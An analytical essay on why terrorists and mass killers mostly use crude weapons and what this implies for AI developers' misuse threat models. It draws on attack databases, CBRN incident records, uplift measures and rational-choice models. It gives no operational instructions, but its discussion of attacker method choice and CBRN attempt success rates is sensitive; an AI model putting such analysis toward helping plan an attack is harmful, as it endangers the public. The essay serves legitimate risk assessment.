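# Why attackers choose crude means, and what that implies for AI misuse threat models

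## What counts as a crude attack, and the argument about AI that rests on it

Terrorists, mass shooters and other people who set out to kill in public mostly use guns, knives, vehicles and simple bombs. Guns and several types of bomb account for more than 80 percent of the past decade's terrorist attacks, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (Byman and Subrahmanian, 2026), a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

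Officials have often feared more sophisticated attacks. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, recall that the prospect of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction was a major part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003, and that President Obama warned in 2009 of al-Qaeda attacking with a few keystrokes. Meanwhile, attackers were learning how much they could do with a knife or a van. Nobody can yet confidently attribute a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

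The same worries now shape the safety frameworks published by developers of the most capable AI models, which state what dangerous abilities in a model would trigger extra precautions. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, surveyed twelve developers with such frameworks and found that nearly all of the frameworks set triggers for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Some terrorism researchers think this emphasis is badly out of proportion. Judging whether they are right requires distinguishing a few terms that people tend to confuse.

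### Threat models and two kinds of uplift

A threat model describes who might do harm, how they might do it, how likely the harm is, and what would result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that OpenAI keeps a threat model for each category of danger it tracks, and tracks a category only if it can identify a plausible causal route to severe harm. A stabbing, though terrible, falls well below the scale of harm this test is meant to cover.

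The attacker is often the least detailed part of a threat model. In Zhang's survey, Amazon describes its CBRN attacker only as "a non-subject matter expert". Magic, a smaller developer, is far more specific about its cyber attacker, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars of computing. Several developers don't describe an attacker at all. To fix this, Zhang proposes that developers specify six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. The list is sensible, but it covers only what an attacker has. It leaves out what the attacker wants and which method they would pick given a free choice, which is what the dispute over crude attacks is about.

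Capability uplift is how much better people perform a task with AI than with the tools they already had. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express it as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with the AI) ÷ (performance of people without it)

The people without the AI still get search engines and other ordinary tools. A U of 1 means the AI adds nothing, and a U of 5 means people do five times as well with it. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices with access to several language models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only an internet search, so U was roughly 4. If people could not do the task at all without the AI, the denominator is zero and U becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a separate warning sign, because the AI has made a capable attacker out of someone who posed no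 such threat before.

Risk uplift is how much AI adds to expected real-world harm, after allowing for how many attackers there are, what they choose to do and how often they fail. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) defines it as a difference in expected harm per year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) builds the estimate from parts, which in simplified form multiply together:

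expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An analyst calculates the product of the four factors for a world where attackers make little or no use of AI, calculates it again with AI, and subtracts the first result from the second. The novice trial bears on only one factor, the chance of success, and only on the part of it that depends on knowledge. A fourfold gain there barely changes the product if almost nobody attempts an attack, but a tiny gain changes it a lot if the damage would be enormous. Converting the uplift measured in the trial into a change in the product is hard enough that Righetti (2025) devotes a whole report to it, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*.

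A lone actor is a person who plans and carries out an attack without direction from a group. Any account of how attackers choose their methods should include both lone-actor terrorists and mass murderers, because *Disaggregating Lone-actor Grievance-fuelled Violence* (2022) found considerable overlap between the offenders earlier researchers had placed in these two categories.

### What makes a method crude

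Crude means are attack methods that need little skill, few steps, ordinary materials and little time. Sophisticated means need specialist skill, many steps that depend on one another, or controlled materials. A method can be crude in one of these respects and sophisticated in another.

Skill is the most obvious factor, though only the extra skill an attack demands matters. Driving a truck takes months to learn, but hundreds of millions of people have already learned it for other reasons. The number of steps matters because each step adds a chance of failure. If each step has an independent 90 percent chance of working, a two-step plan works 81 percent of the time and a twenty-step plan about 12 percent. Materials range from common kitchen items to items that governments license and track. Attacks also differ in the time they take. *An Example Safety Case* assumes that a novice pursuing its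 hypothetical route to large-scale harm must put in at least two weeks before the effort counts as an attempt, while a knife attack involves no comparable project.

Crude attacks are usually also harder to detect and more reliable, but neither property is part of what makes them crude. A short plan with ordinary materials gives the police less to notice, but sophisticated methods can also help attackers avoid detection. In 2010 al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen sent bombs to the United States as air freight, hidden in office printers, and the first checks in Britain found nothing. Suzanne Raine's *Keeping it simple*, in Engelsberg Ideas, explains that the Saudi interior minister had supplied the tracking numbers, so the plot failed even though the bombs were well hidden. Crude weapons can also be unreliable. Homemade bombs can go off early, and they killed many members of the Provisional IRA who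 were handling them.

It helps to keep "crude" away from three words that sound like it.

"Crude" can mean cheap, but a cheap weapon can still be complicated. In *Policing Terrorism*, a guide for American police chiefs from the Justice Department's COPS Office, Newman and Clarke (2008) cite estimates that an older shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, a complicated military weapon, could cost as little as a few hundred dollars on the black market, less than many rifles. They knew of no case in which terrorists had used one against a US airliner.

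"Improvised" means that the attacker made or adapted the weapon, which is different from its being crude. A factory-made rifle is crude in the sense used here, although it isn't improvised. The printer bombs were improvised but highly sophisticated. Flaherty (2018), in *The Dynamic Field of Terrorist Weapons Options*, separates copies of existing weapons, wholly new weapons, conventional small arms and everyday objects used for violence, and argues that attackers move back and forth among them rather than progressing steadily from simple to complex.

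The most misleading word is "minor", because crude attacks can kill a great many people. START's *Terrorist attacks involving firearms more likely to be lethal*, from a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, reports that gun attacks are generally more likely to kill than other types, including attacks with explosives. Raine, who worked on counter-terrorism in the British Foreign Office, sees no clear correlation between an attack's complexity and its effect. In 2016, a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, several times the death toll of the Aum Shinrikyo cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway.

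### Simplest for whom?

The simplest available method is the one that serves a particular attacker's aim with the least effort. Attackers differ in their aims, in the methods available to them, and in how much effort each method takes them.

The effort a method takes depends on who attempts it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) distinguishes lone actors, who can get information from AI but still have to do the physical work themselves, from organised groups, which pool skills and equipment, and from insiders, who can get past the checks that stop everyone else. A method that is very difficult for a lone actor may be routine for someone whose job already involves the materials. US investigators came to believe that such a person sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

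An attacker's aims matter just as much. Koehler-Derrick and Milton argue that a group's goals and size explain why some terrorist groups lean towards guns and others towards bombs. A gun is precise but exposes the shooter, and a group that wants to kill one official has different needs from one that wants to close a city centre. Newman and Clarke similarly argue that environmental extremists, whose attacks are small and carefully aimed, would gain nothing from mass destruction. Flaherty suggests that some attackers may also use a complex weapon to assert their superiority.

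The argument is harder to apply to attackers who want to kill as many people as possible and have no supporters to lose. Byman and Subrahmanian think nihilistic individuals and apocalyptic cults pose a greater biological weapons danger than ordinary terrorist groups do. A knife may not achieve such an attacker's aim, and the simplest method that would could be a sophisticated one.

### Two lists of what attackers look for

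Researchers have used the theory of affordances to explain in general what makes a method attractive. The psychologist James Gibson developed the theory to describe what an environment offers an animal. A tree can offer escape, food or a lookout, depending on the animal. In technology, an affordance is something a person can do with a tool, whether or not its designer intended it. For example, a truck's engine and load space are features, while the possibility of killing someone with it is an affordance its makers never intended.

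Glazzard and colleagues apply the theory to AI, and two of its refinements are useful. A hidden affordance is a real use that people do not easily notice. The researchers think terrorists are good at finding these in everyday objects. A false affordance is a use that a tool appears to offer but does not. An example would be a chatbot's attack plan that reads like expert advice but fails in practice.

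The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman drew up the better-known list in 2007 from research on how to prevent ordinary crime by making it harder to commit. They argue that attackers favour weapons that are Multipurpose, Undetectable, Removable (light enough for one or two people to carry), Destructive, Enjoyable to use, Reliable, Obtainable, Uncomplicated and Safe for the user, which gives the acronym MURDEROUS. In their police guide, they call availability perhaps the most important of the nine criteria. They add that weapons of mass destruction meet few of them, because they are hard to get, complicated, unpredictable, and liable to harm the attackers' own sympathisers.

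Audrey Kurth Cronin, a political scientist, reached something similar from history. Her book *Power to the People* (2019) studies how dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle spread, and gives ten characteristics of the technologies that violent groups and individuals take up. Glazzard and colleagues sort all nineteen items from the two lists under three heads:

| | MURDEROUS | Cronin's ten |
|---|---|---|
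| Capability (what the technology can do) | multipurpose, removable, reliable | multi-use, transportable, mature, customizable, concealable |
| Availability (how easily an attacker can exploit it) | obtainable, undetectable, uncomplicated, safe | commercially available, accessible, cheap, simple to use |
| Effect (what it achieves) | destructive, enjoyable | effective |

The sorting is a little arbitrary, since "concealable" and "undetectable" are in different rows. Still, only three of the nineteen items concern what the attack achieves, and most of the rest concern some form of convenience. Cronin's wording also changes within the book. The version in its conclusion, which Hammes (2020) summarises in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* and Ruth Howes quotes in a review for the American Physical Society, adds that the technology should be symbolically resonant. That item could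 instead favour exotic weapons that frighten people out of proportion to the number they kill.

Neither list can be relied on heavily yet because, as Glazzard and colleagues point out, nobody has empirically tested and validated either one. Newman and Clarke say they arrived at theirs "by trying to think like terrorists", though they doubt that research would overturn the basic idea. *Situational Crime Prevention and Terrorism* (Freilich, Gruenewald and Mandala, 2018) reviewed ten years of studies and found much support for the general approach of preventing terrorism by reducing opportunities, but also problems of data and method that prevented a full evaluation of MURDEROUS.

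Cronin's list has a different problem. Deborah Avant, in a scholars' roundtable on the book (Law, Avant and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable XII-14*), objects that almost all of the criteria also describe technology that spreads for good uses. A bicycle, for example, is cheap, portable and easy to use. The list can explain afterwards why attackers took up dynamite, but it can't predict which of many popular products they will take up next. Both lists also leave their criteria unweighted. The shoulder-fired missile is portable, destructive, obtainable and cheap, yet terrorists have mostly left it alone, presumably because it is complicated. MURDEROUS provides no basis for concluding that this one drawback should outweigh the four advantages.

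Some harder evidence supports the item that Newman and Clarke rank highest. Hammes reports that Cronin gathered records of 1,291 bombings from the dynamite era and found that the vast majority took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. This fits the view that attackers use what is near at hand, though supply may not explain the whole pattern, because factories and targets both cluster in industrial regions.

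### Vehicle ramming and September 11

Vehicle ramming is crude by every measure, because it needs only a skill that most adults have, very few steps, an object found on every street and almost no time. It also shows why defining crude attacks by the weapon would fail, since a truck is not a weapon until somebody uses it as one. Flaherty notes that many rammings are not terrorism, which is another reason not to study terrorists alone.

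The attacks of September 11, 2001 are harder to classify. Raine writes that one could call them "devastatingly simple in technical terms", and Byman and Subrahmanian describe them as a new combination of two established methods, hijacking and suicide attack. The hijackers built no new device and needed no controlled material. But the plot took nineteen men, several of whom had to learn to fly, and a long chain of steps that had to come together on four aircraft in one morning. The attack was crude in its materials but not in the skill, steps and time it required. Any one of specialist skill, many dependent steps or controlled materials is enough to make a method sophisticated, so September 11 counts as sophisticated.

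This matters for anyone who counts attacks, because a database that classifies them by weapon will put a lone gunman and a trained team with guns in the same category, though the team's attack may be far more demanding. September 11 also doesn't fit the lists, since an airliner is not portable, easily obtained or remotely safe for the attacker. It also suggests that AI could make an attack more dangerous without changing the weapon, by helping with the organisation. Byman and Subrahmanian doubt that AI would help enough, because they think it may make planning more efficient but does not replace trust, money and experience.

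### The argument in four steps

With the terms in place, the argument about AI is short.

1. Attackers mostly use crude means.
2. They do so because crude means are the easiest ones that serve their aims.
3. AI will not change which means are easiest.
4. So most of the harm that AI adds will come through crude attacks.

If that is right, threat models and safeguards should shift some of their focus from CBRN weapons to ordinary shootings, stabbings, rammings and bombings. A safeguard here is any measure, inside or outside the AI system, that makes misuse harder.

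Glazzard and colleagues make the fullest case for the first three steps of the argument. They hold that attackers still prefer what is cheap and at hand, and that there is little evidence of AI changing this. Byman and Subrahmanian come closest to the fourth step. They expect low-level attackers to become modestly more competent, but no great increase in sophisticated attacks. Neither team endorses the whole argument. Glazzard and colleagues mostly want less attention paid to AI-enabled terrorism of any kind, while Byman and Subrahmanian still recommend sustained work on chemical and biological risks. Some AI researchers seem interested too, as GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, lists a paper on language models and bomb plots among Righetti's publications.

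On the other side, Cronin, in *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, accepts that most attacks use familiar tools but argues that openly available technology now lets small groups do what once took a national army. The forum post *A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism* disputes step 3 more directly. It treats capability as a matter of difficulty instead of something an attacker either has or lacks, and asks how much AI reduces that difficulty. On that view, AI can narrow the gap between sophisticated and crude methods enough to sway the few attackers who were already close to choosing a sophisticated one, even if crude methods remain easier for nearly everyone.

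One logical weakness in the argument is that step 2 can become true by definition. If "serves their aims" means only "is what they chose", every attacker has chosen the easiest method that serves their aims, and the claim predicts nothing. To test it, a researcher has to establish what attackers wanted using other evidence, such as their plans or statements, and then check whether they passed over an easier way to get it.

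Steps 2 and 4 are also in tension. If crude attacks are so easy, attackers hardly need AI, and it may add little. Glazzard and colleagues cite the terrorism scholar Thomas Hegghammer's observation that jihadists seem not to be using generative AI, because they have no operational need for it. The best reply is that crude attacks, though easy to start, are also easy to bungle. Byman and Subrahmanian point out that many fail because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics. They don't expect AI to remove those problems, but a small improvement across many attempts could add up.

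The largest gap in the argument is the step from the number of attacks to the amount of harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI help with ordinary attacks leads to 20 more deaths a year, and that AI help also adds one in ten thousand to the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people. The second effect adds an expected 100 deaths a year, five times as many as the first, though in almost every year it would cause none. Steps 1 to 3 could therefore all hold for the typical attacker while the conclusion is false. The argument also needs the premise that, even with AI's help, a successful sophisticated attack stays unlikely enough that ordinary attacks do more expected harm.

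## What the records of attacks and plots show

Attack databases can test the first step of the argument, that attackers mostly use crude means. The best known is the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), the START consortium's record of more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. According to Our World in Data's *Share of deaths from terrorism* (2023), the GTD covers politically or ideologically motivated attacks by anyone other than a state, from targeted killings to setting fire to phone masts. It excludes government violence, lawful warfare, profit-driven crime and most American school shootings.

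### Weapons worldwide, in Europe and in the United States

*Half-a-Century of Terrorist Attacks* (Tin, Margus and Ciottone, 2021) sorts 168,003 GTD attacks from 1970 to 2019 by weapon. Explosives account for 49 percent and firearms for 27 percent. Their combined share of 76 percent is a little below the figure of over 80 percent that CSIS gives for the last decade. CBRN weapons account for 0.2 percent.

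A worldwide average is a poor guide to any one country. START (2015) counted 2,646 attacks in the United States between 1970 and 2014 and 139,320 everywhere else, so American attacks barely affect the total. Three other counts better match the places where AI developers expect misuse to be reported and prosecuted. A study by Tessler and colleagues, reported by Medical Xpress (2017), covers 2,817 attacks in Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) covers the EU in 2025. START's *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States* (2025) covers January 2023 to July 2024 and includes school shootings, workplace attacks and planned hate crimes as well as terrorism.

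| Record | Bombs | Guns | Fire | Blades | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, attacks, 1970–2019 (Tin and colleagues) | 49% | 27% | – | – | – |
| Western countries, attacks, 2002–2016 (Medical Xpress) | 49% | 9% | 36% | – | 5% |
| EU, attacks and foiled plots, 2025 (Europol) | 24% | 11% | 16% | 33% | 2% |
| US, attacks and foiled plots, 2023–24 (START) | 9% | 57% | 19% | 9% | 3% |

Guns and bombs made up only 16 of the 45 cases in the EU, a departure from the usual pattern. But knives, fires and vans are, if anything, cruder than guns, so the European figures support step 1 better than the worldwide ones do. The support is strongest among lone actors, who carried out 12 of the 22 attacks that went ahead. Nine of them used a blade, one a gun, one a vehicle and one an incendiary device.

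This test is weakest for bombs, because the category covers everything from hand grenades to al-Qaeda's printer bombs. Most bombings are presumably much simpler than the printer plot, but the weapon shares can't confirm that. Bombings make up half of the cases in two of the four records, so the limitation affects much of the data.

### The American move from bombs to guns

For most of the century after a wagon bomb killed 30 people on Wall Street in 1920, American terrorists preferred bombs. Hoffman and Ware (2024), in *How Far-Right Terrorists Learned to Stop Worrying and Leave the Bomb*, count 2,500 bombings in 18 months in 1971 and 1972. They argue that the preferred tactic today is the mass shooting, which is far simpler. Their examples include the bombings in Oklahoma City in 1995 and at the Atlanta Olympics in 1996, and the later shootings at a synagogue near San Diego, at a Walmart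 in El Paso, and in Buffalo.

Guns featured in roughly 12 percent of American terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2014, according to START's older report, and in 57 percent of the plots and attacks in the 2023–24 data. The two figures don't measure the same thing. The newer database includes school and workplace shootings that the Global Terrorism Database, the source of the older figure, mostly leaves out. Including them would raise the share of guns even if no terrorist had changed weapons.

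The figure of 2,500 bombings in 18 months has a similar problem. It is nearly as high as the GTD's count of American attacks of every kind over 45 years, so the two sources must define their subject very differently. The move to guns is probably real, given the cases that Hoffman and Ware describe, but subtracting one database from another can't reliably measure its size.

The move to firearms also made attacks deadlier. START found that 40 percent of American terrorist attacks with firearms between 1970 and 2014 killed someone, compared with 4 percent of attacks without them. Part of that gap exists because many bombers and arsonists aim only to destroy property. Left-wing and anarchist attackers, who carried out half of Europe's completed attacks in 2025, also mostly targeted buildings and vehicles, and harmed nobody.

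### Counting chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks

The GTD is too broad for studying rare weapons, so researchers use a specialist source, the University of Maryland's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* (2024). Righetti used a version that lists 581 attempts since 1990 to obtain a CBRN weapon and counts 263 of them (45 percent) as successful. Individuals succeeded less often, in 21 of 82 attempts (26 percent). Attempts involving biological agents succeeded in 26 of 130 cases (20 percent), and those by individuals succeeded in 10 of 48 (21 percent).

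An "attempt" can be as little as a group discussing whether to seek a CBRN agent, according to an earlier description of the data in War on the Rocks. The 263 "successes" are probably attacks and attempted attacks, though Righetti takes success to mean obtaining a weapon. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal*, describes a slightly newer version with 593 events, where the "success" column is the share of events that reached an attack or attempted attack. Binder counts 284 of these, 28 of them biological, which is close enough to Righetti's numbers to suggest the same definition.

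Few of these events killed many people. Only 65 of Binder's 284 events are known to have killed anyone with the agent itself. Known deaths total 546 over 35 years, though nobody has published a figure for 28 of the events. By comparison, gun attacks in START's American data killed 291 people, including some of the attackers, in 19 months.

Looking only at biological weapons in the 20th century, Carus found 14 cases of terrorists who were interested in one, and eight who acquired one. That is 57 percent, nearly three times the rate in the Maryland data. Righetti, who cites the count, expects the 57 percent figure to overstate the chance that someone could obtain a dangerous virus, partly because successes are easier to notice than attempts. Success also looks rarer if a researcher counts every group that once talked about anthrax rather than only the serious cases.

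Some CBRN attacks are unsophisticated too. Chemicals featured in 83.5 percent of the attacks and attempts, and some were ordinary industrial chemicals such as chlorine. Every biological attack or attempt since 2011 has used a toxin, which is a poison made by a living thing and cannot spread from person to person. The last radiological case was in 2009. Even the GTD's figure of 0.2 percent therefore overstates how often terrorists use the kind of weapon that worries AI developers most.

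The attacks also come in bursts. Binder traces three surges to the Aum Shinrikyo cult in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. At least 43 percent of the attacks took place during an active insurgency. An average yearly rate mostly reflects whether one of a few unusual groups was active.

### The Pulse nightclub and the anthrax letters

Peter Bergen, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), compares two American attacks. In 2016 Omar Mateen, who had no training from a terrorist group, shot dead 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando with semi-automatic weapons. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, although the man the FBI held solely responsible, Bruce Ivins, was one of the country's leading biological weapons researchers.

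The comparison between the anthrax letters and the Pulse shooting is good evidence that expertise in a sophisticated weapon doesn't guarantee more deaths than an amateur can cause with a rifle, but it is poor evidence about which weapon is more dangerous in general. Pulse was the deadliest terrorist attack in the United States since September 11, so it is the worst case from a long list of shootings, while the anthrax letters come from a very short list of biological attacks. The longer list would probably include the deadliest attack even if the two weapons were equally deadly.

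Chemical and biological attacks have been rare, but on average they injured many more people than terrorist attacks as a whole. In the 2023–24 data, completed gun attacks killed or injured an average of about 1.8 people. Tin and colleagues found that nonfatal injuries worldwide averaged 50 per chemical attack and 29 per biological attack, compared with 3 per terrorist attack overall. A few very large events can produce averages this high, and the Tokyo subway attack alone injured more than 1,000 people. Still, counting only deaths understates the harm these weapons have done.

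### Foiled, abandoned and hidden plots

Most of these figures cover completed attacks, which a keynote abstract from the University of Oslo describes as the visible tip of an iceberg. In *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism*, Hegghammer and Ketchley (2023) argue that such figures measure terrorism badly because of "plot attrition", the tendency of plots to collapse through police action or for other reasons. Using data on jihadism in Europe, they found that common research designs can give different results depending on whether researchers count plots or attacks. Adjusting for the capability of a country's security services didn't fix the problem.

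In Europol's latest figures, which group looks more active depends on whether failed and foiled attacks are counted. Left-wing and anarchist attackers completed 11 attacks in 2025, and jihadists completed nine. Police also foiled 15 jihadist plots but no left-wing or anarchist ones. With failed and foiled cases included, the totals were 24 for jihadists and 12 for left-wing and anarchist attackers.

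Counting only completed attacks also makes bombs look less popular than they are. In the American data, attackers carried out 85 percent of the plots involving incendiary devices, 49 percent of those involving sharp objects, 42 percent of those involving guns and only 26 percent of those involving explosives. There were about six and a half gun cases for every bomb case, but more than ten completed gun attacks for every completed bombing.

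Leaving out plots lowers the count of CBRN events even more, since over half of Binder's 593 events never reached an attack. Even a generous correction for missing plots would not overturn step 1, however. *Breaking taboos*, a journal article on insurgents and CBRN weapons, reports that the GTD recorded 433 CBRN incidents among 181,691 up to 2017. If the GTD had missed nine more plots for every CBRN incident it recorded, the CBRN share would rise from 0.24 percent to a little over 2 percent, and it would rise less if the missing gun and bomb plots were also added.

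Step 2, which says that attackers choose crude means because these are the easiest that serve their aims, is more open to challenge. Binder lists 32 CBRN plots that the plotters are known to have abandoned, 12 of which were followed by a conventional plot. Other attackers may have considered poison or disease, given up without telling anyone, and been recorded only as gunmen or bombers. Binder regards this as possible but not demonstrated. If it is common, some crude attacks were a second choice, and removing whatever put the attackers off would matter more than one would infer from the share of attacks using each weapon.

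According to *American Jihadi Terrorism*, civil liberties groups argue that people who plan attacks alongside informants and undercover agents may be quite unlike real terrorists. If so, a count of foiled plots partly reflects police activity.

Secrecy also leaves gaps in the records. Binder's team worked only from public sources and couldn't establish the education of 393 of the 541 people in its database of individual CBRN offenders. More than a third of those with a known location operated in the United States, which Binder puts down mainly to the openness of American courts. The data on China come almost entirely from one government announcement, which attributed 22 events in 1998 to a single group.

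Records can also overcount attacks by including hoaxes and exaggerated claims. START excludes threats that officials called hoaxes or not credible, but reports from a war zone get no such screening. Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, cites a private tally of 76 chemical attacks by the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria and warns that it may be substantially inflated. The sources were the Syrian government and the Islamic State, both of which wanted the number to look high. International inspectors verified only a handful of the alleged mustard gas attacks.

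The most awkward gap in the records is that the main CBRN database mostly leaves out ordinary criminals, because of how terrorism is defined. Binder's team began a separate database for them, which so far has 71 events, nearly all since 2014, with at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. The database of individual offenders covers both terrorists and ordinary criminals. In it, 12 people acting alone carried out attacks that killed five or more. They killed 203 people in total. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. A threat model built from terrorism records alone would miss the individuals who have killed the most people with CBRN weapons.

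### What an empty record can rule out

*WMD Terrorism* (Ackerman and Jacome, 2018) found no unequivocal case of a non-state attacker using a weapon of mass destruction, which it defines by catastrophic effects and not merely by the agent. It also found no successful mass-casualty attack with a contagious disease. This absence is only weak evidence that such attacks are extremely unlikely, as some simple statistics show.

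Suppose an attack of some kind has the same chance p of happening every year, and that one year has no effect on the next. The chance that n years pass without an attack is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with an empty record, statisticians set that chance at 5 percent and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This shortcut is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 30 years without an event, the rule gives an upper limit of 10 percent on the yearly chance of one, at 95 percent confidence (the exact limit is 9.5 percent). If the true chance were above the limit, 30 years in a row without an event would happen less than one time in twenty. The true chance could be well below the limit, even close to zero.

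Lower values of p show the difficulty:

| If the yearly chance were | 30 empty years would have a probability of |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 97% |

If a type of attack hasn't happened in 30 years, that is strong evidence against a yearly chance of 10 percent and some evidence against 5 percent, but it hardly helps distinguish 1 percent from 0.1 percent. For an attack that kills a million people, a 1 percent yearly chance means 10,000 expected deaths a year, and a 0.1 percent chance means 1,000. Tin and colleagues counted 339,435 deaths from terrorism over 50 years, or about 6,800 a year. A danger with more expected deaths a year than all recorded terrorism could therefore go 30 years without appearing in any database, though that doesn't make it likely.

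Counting attempts instead of years does not lower the upper limit on the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack. The Maryland database has about 65 biological events that involved something other than a toxin. None led to mass casualties, so the rule of three puts the chance of success at no more than about 4.6 percent per attempt. The database covers 35 years, with almost two such attempts a year, so the yearly limit is just under 9 percent. The rule gives the same limit when applied directly to 35 years without a mass-casualty attack. To lower it, an analyst needs different evidence, such as how capable the plotters were and how far they got.

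The rule also wrongly assumes that the chance of an attack is the same every year. CBRN attacks come in bursts when particular groups are active, and the chance can change with technology. The GTD figures that Our World in Data published in 2023 stop at 2021, and the public CBRN database was last updated at the end of 2024. Even a tight limit calculated from those years would apply to attackers who had, at most, much weaker AI than people can use now.

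A single judgement can determine whether the record contains any mass-destruction attacks. Ackerman and Jacome mention the 1984 disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, which killed several thousand people, as a possible case of sabotage. If investigators established that someone had meant to cause those deaths, the count would go from zero to one.

### Forecasts that did not come true

When there are too few records to judge a risk, governments often ask experts. Righetti reports that experts surveyed by the US senator Richard Lugar in 2005 put the chance of a CBRN attack within five years at 50 percent. Leitenberg groups the survey with warnings from the political scientist Graham Allison and others that a mass-casualty attack would come within five or ten years. No such attack came, and Leitenberg attributes the predictions to the mood after 2001, when apprehension "essentially fed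 on itself".

How wrong the survey was depends partly on what counts as an attack. If any CBRN attack counts, the forecast came true within two years, because Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. But Bergen's account suggests that the deaths came from the blasts rather than the chlorine, which is not the kind of attack the warnings were about.

If the experts meant a mass-casualty attack, none happened in the five years they forecast. That is weak evidence against their estimate, because an event with a 50 percent chance fails to happen half the time. The absence of such an attack in the 20 years after 2005 is stronger evidence. A 50 percent chance over five years is about 13 percent a year, and at that rate the chance of 20 years without an attack would have been only about 6 percent. The experts forecast only the first five of those years, so this tests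 the rate they implied and not their actual prediction, but it suggests that the rate was too high.

Forecasters can also disagree widely when they use similar methods. Righetti notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached very different conclusions. Expert judgement is therefore an unreliable substitute for missing data, but its failures don't show that the danger is negligible. If the chance of an attack were 1 percent a year, far below what the Lugar survey implied, there would still have been about an 82 percent chance of no attack in the same 20 years.

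## Why attackers settle on simple methods

Step 2 of the argument claims that attackers use crude means because these are the easiest way to serve their aims. Counting the weapons used in past attacks can't test that claim, because several different explanations would produce the same count. Attackers might compare the alternatives and prefer guns and knives. They might never look at the alternatives, or copy somebody else's attack, or worry about what their supporters would think. Or they might badly want a more destructive weapon and be unable to get it. These explanations fit the past about equally well, but they imply very different responses if a sophisticated method became easier.

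### Comparing methods, or taking the first that will do

Criminologists often start from rational choice theory, which Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke (co-author of the MURDEROUS list) developed in the 1980s. It holds that offenders weigh effort and risk against reward when deciding whether and how to commit a crime. Cornish and Clarke didn't think offenders calculate well, since they work with little time, patchy information and whatever skills they have. The theory assumes only that offenders' choices respond to effort, risk and reward as they see them.

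A simple example with invented numbers makes this more precise. Suppose an attacker values a method like this:

value = chance of success × effect − cost

An attacker who maximises expected value can prefer a crude method to a sophisticated one that would do thirty times as much if it worked. For example, a crude method that has an 80 percent chance of achieving an effect worth 10, and uses resources worth 2, has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6. A sophisticated method that has a 2 percent chance of achieving an effect worth 300, and uses resources worth 5, has an expected value of only 0.02 × 300 − 5 = 1.

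If some form of aid raises B's chance of success to 10 percent, B's value rises to 25 and the attacker switches to it. Less effective aid could also be enough, because B overtakes A once its chance of success passes about 3.7 percent.

"Effect" can mean more than the number of deaths. *Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries* (Ackerman, Bale and colleagues, 2014) lists many possible aims of a chemical attack, including killing one chosen person, making a business district unusable, and showing off technical skill. An attacker who cares mainly about shock might value an exotic weapon highly even if it killed few people.

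The result is different if attackers satisfice, the economist Herbert Simon's term for taking the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. An attacker who wants at least an even chance of success rejects B whether its chance is 2 percent or 10 percent, however much its value has risen. An attacker who already has a good enough method may never examine B, and so never learn that it has become easier.

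### Groups that need to succeed

Organisations have reasons for caution that individuals lack. *Responding to Terrorism Across the Technological Spectrum* (Hoffman, 1994) describes terrorist groups as revolutionary in their politics but conservative in their operations, because a group must keep succeeding to survive. Such a group prefers a modest, reliable success to a gamble on a spectacular one.

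Hoffman's evidence is the RAND Corporation's chronology of international terrorism from 1968 onwards. Bombings made up 46 percent of the attacks, and their yearly share rarely fell below 40 percent or rose above 50, even though weapons and electronics changed a great deal over the quarter of a century covered. Hoffman also argues that tactics become rarer as they become more complex, but the figures support this less well. Hijackings were twice as common as assassinations, at 12 percent of attacks against 6 percent, though seizing an airliner is hardly simpler than shooting an official.

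Failure doesn't always hurt a group, either. Hoffman himself points out that the Provisional IRA's 1984 bomb in Brighton failed to kill Margaret Thatcher but made headlines around the world. Suppose that, in the example above, a failed attempt at B brings publicity worth 6, while a failed attempt at A brings none. B's value then rises from 1 to almost 7 and overtakes A's, even though B is no more likely to succeed than before. Fear of failure should therefore do less to restrain a group that mainly wants attention.

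Lawfare's *Drivers of Terrorist Innovation* says that many groups are reluctant to risk failure on something new, but that an innovation can be very effective because defences concentrate on familiar tactics.

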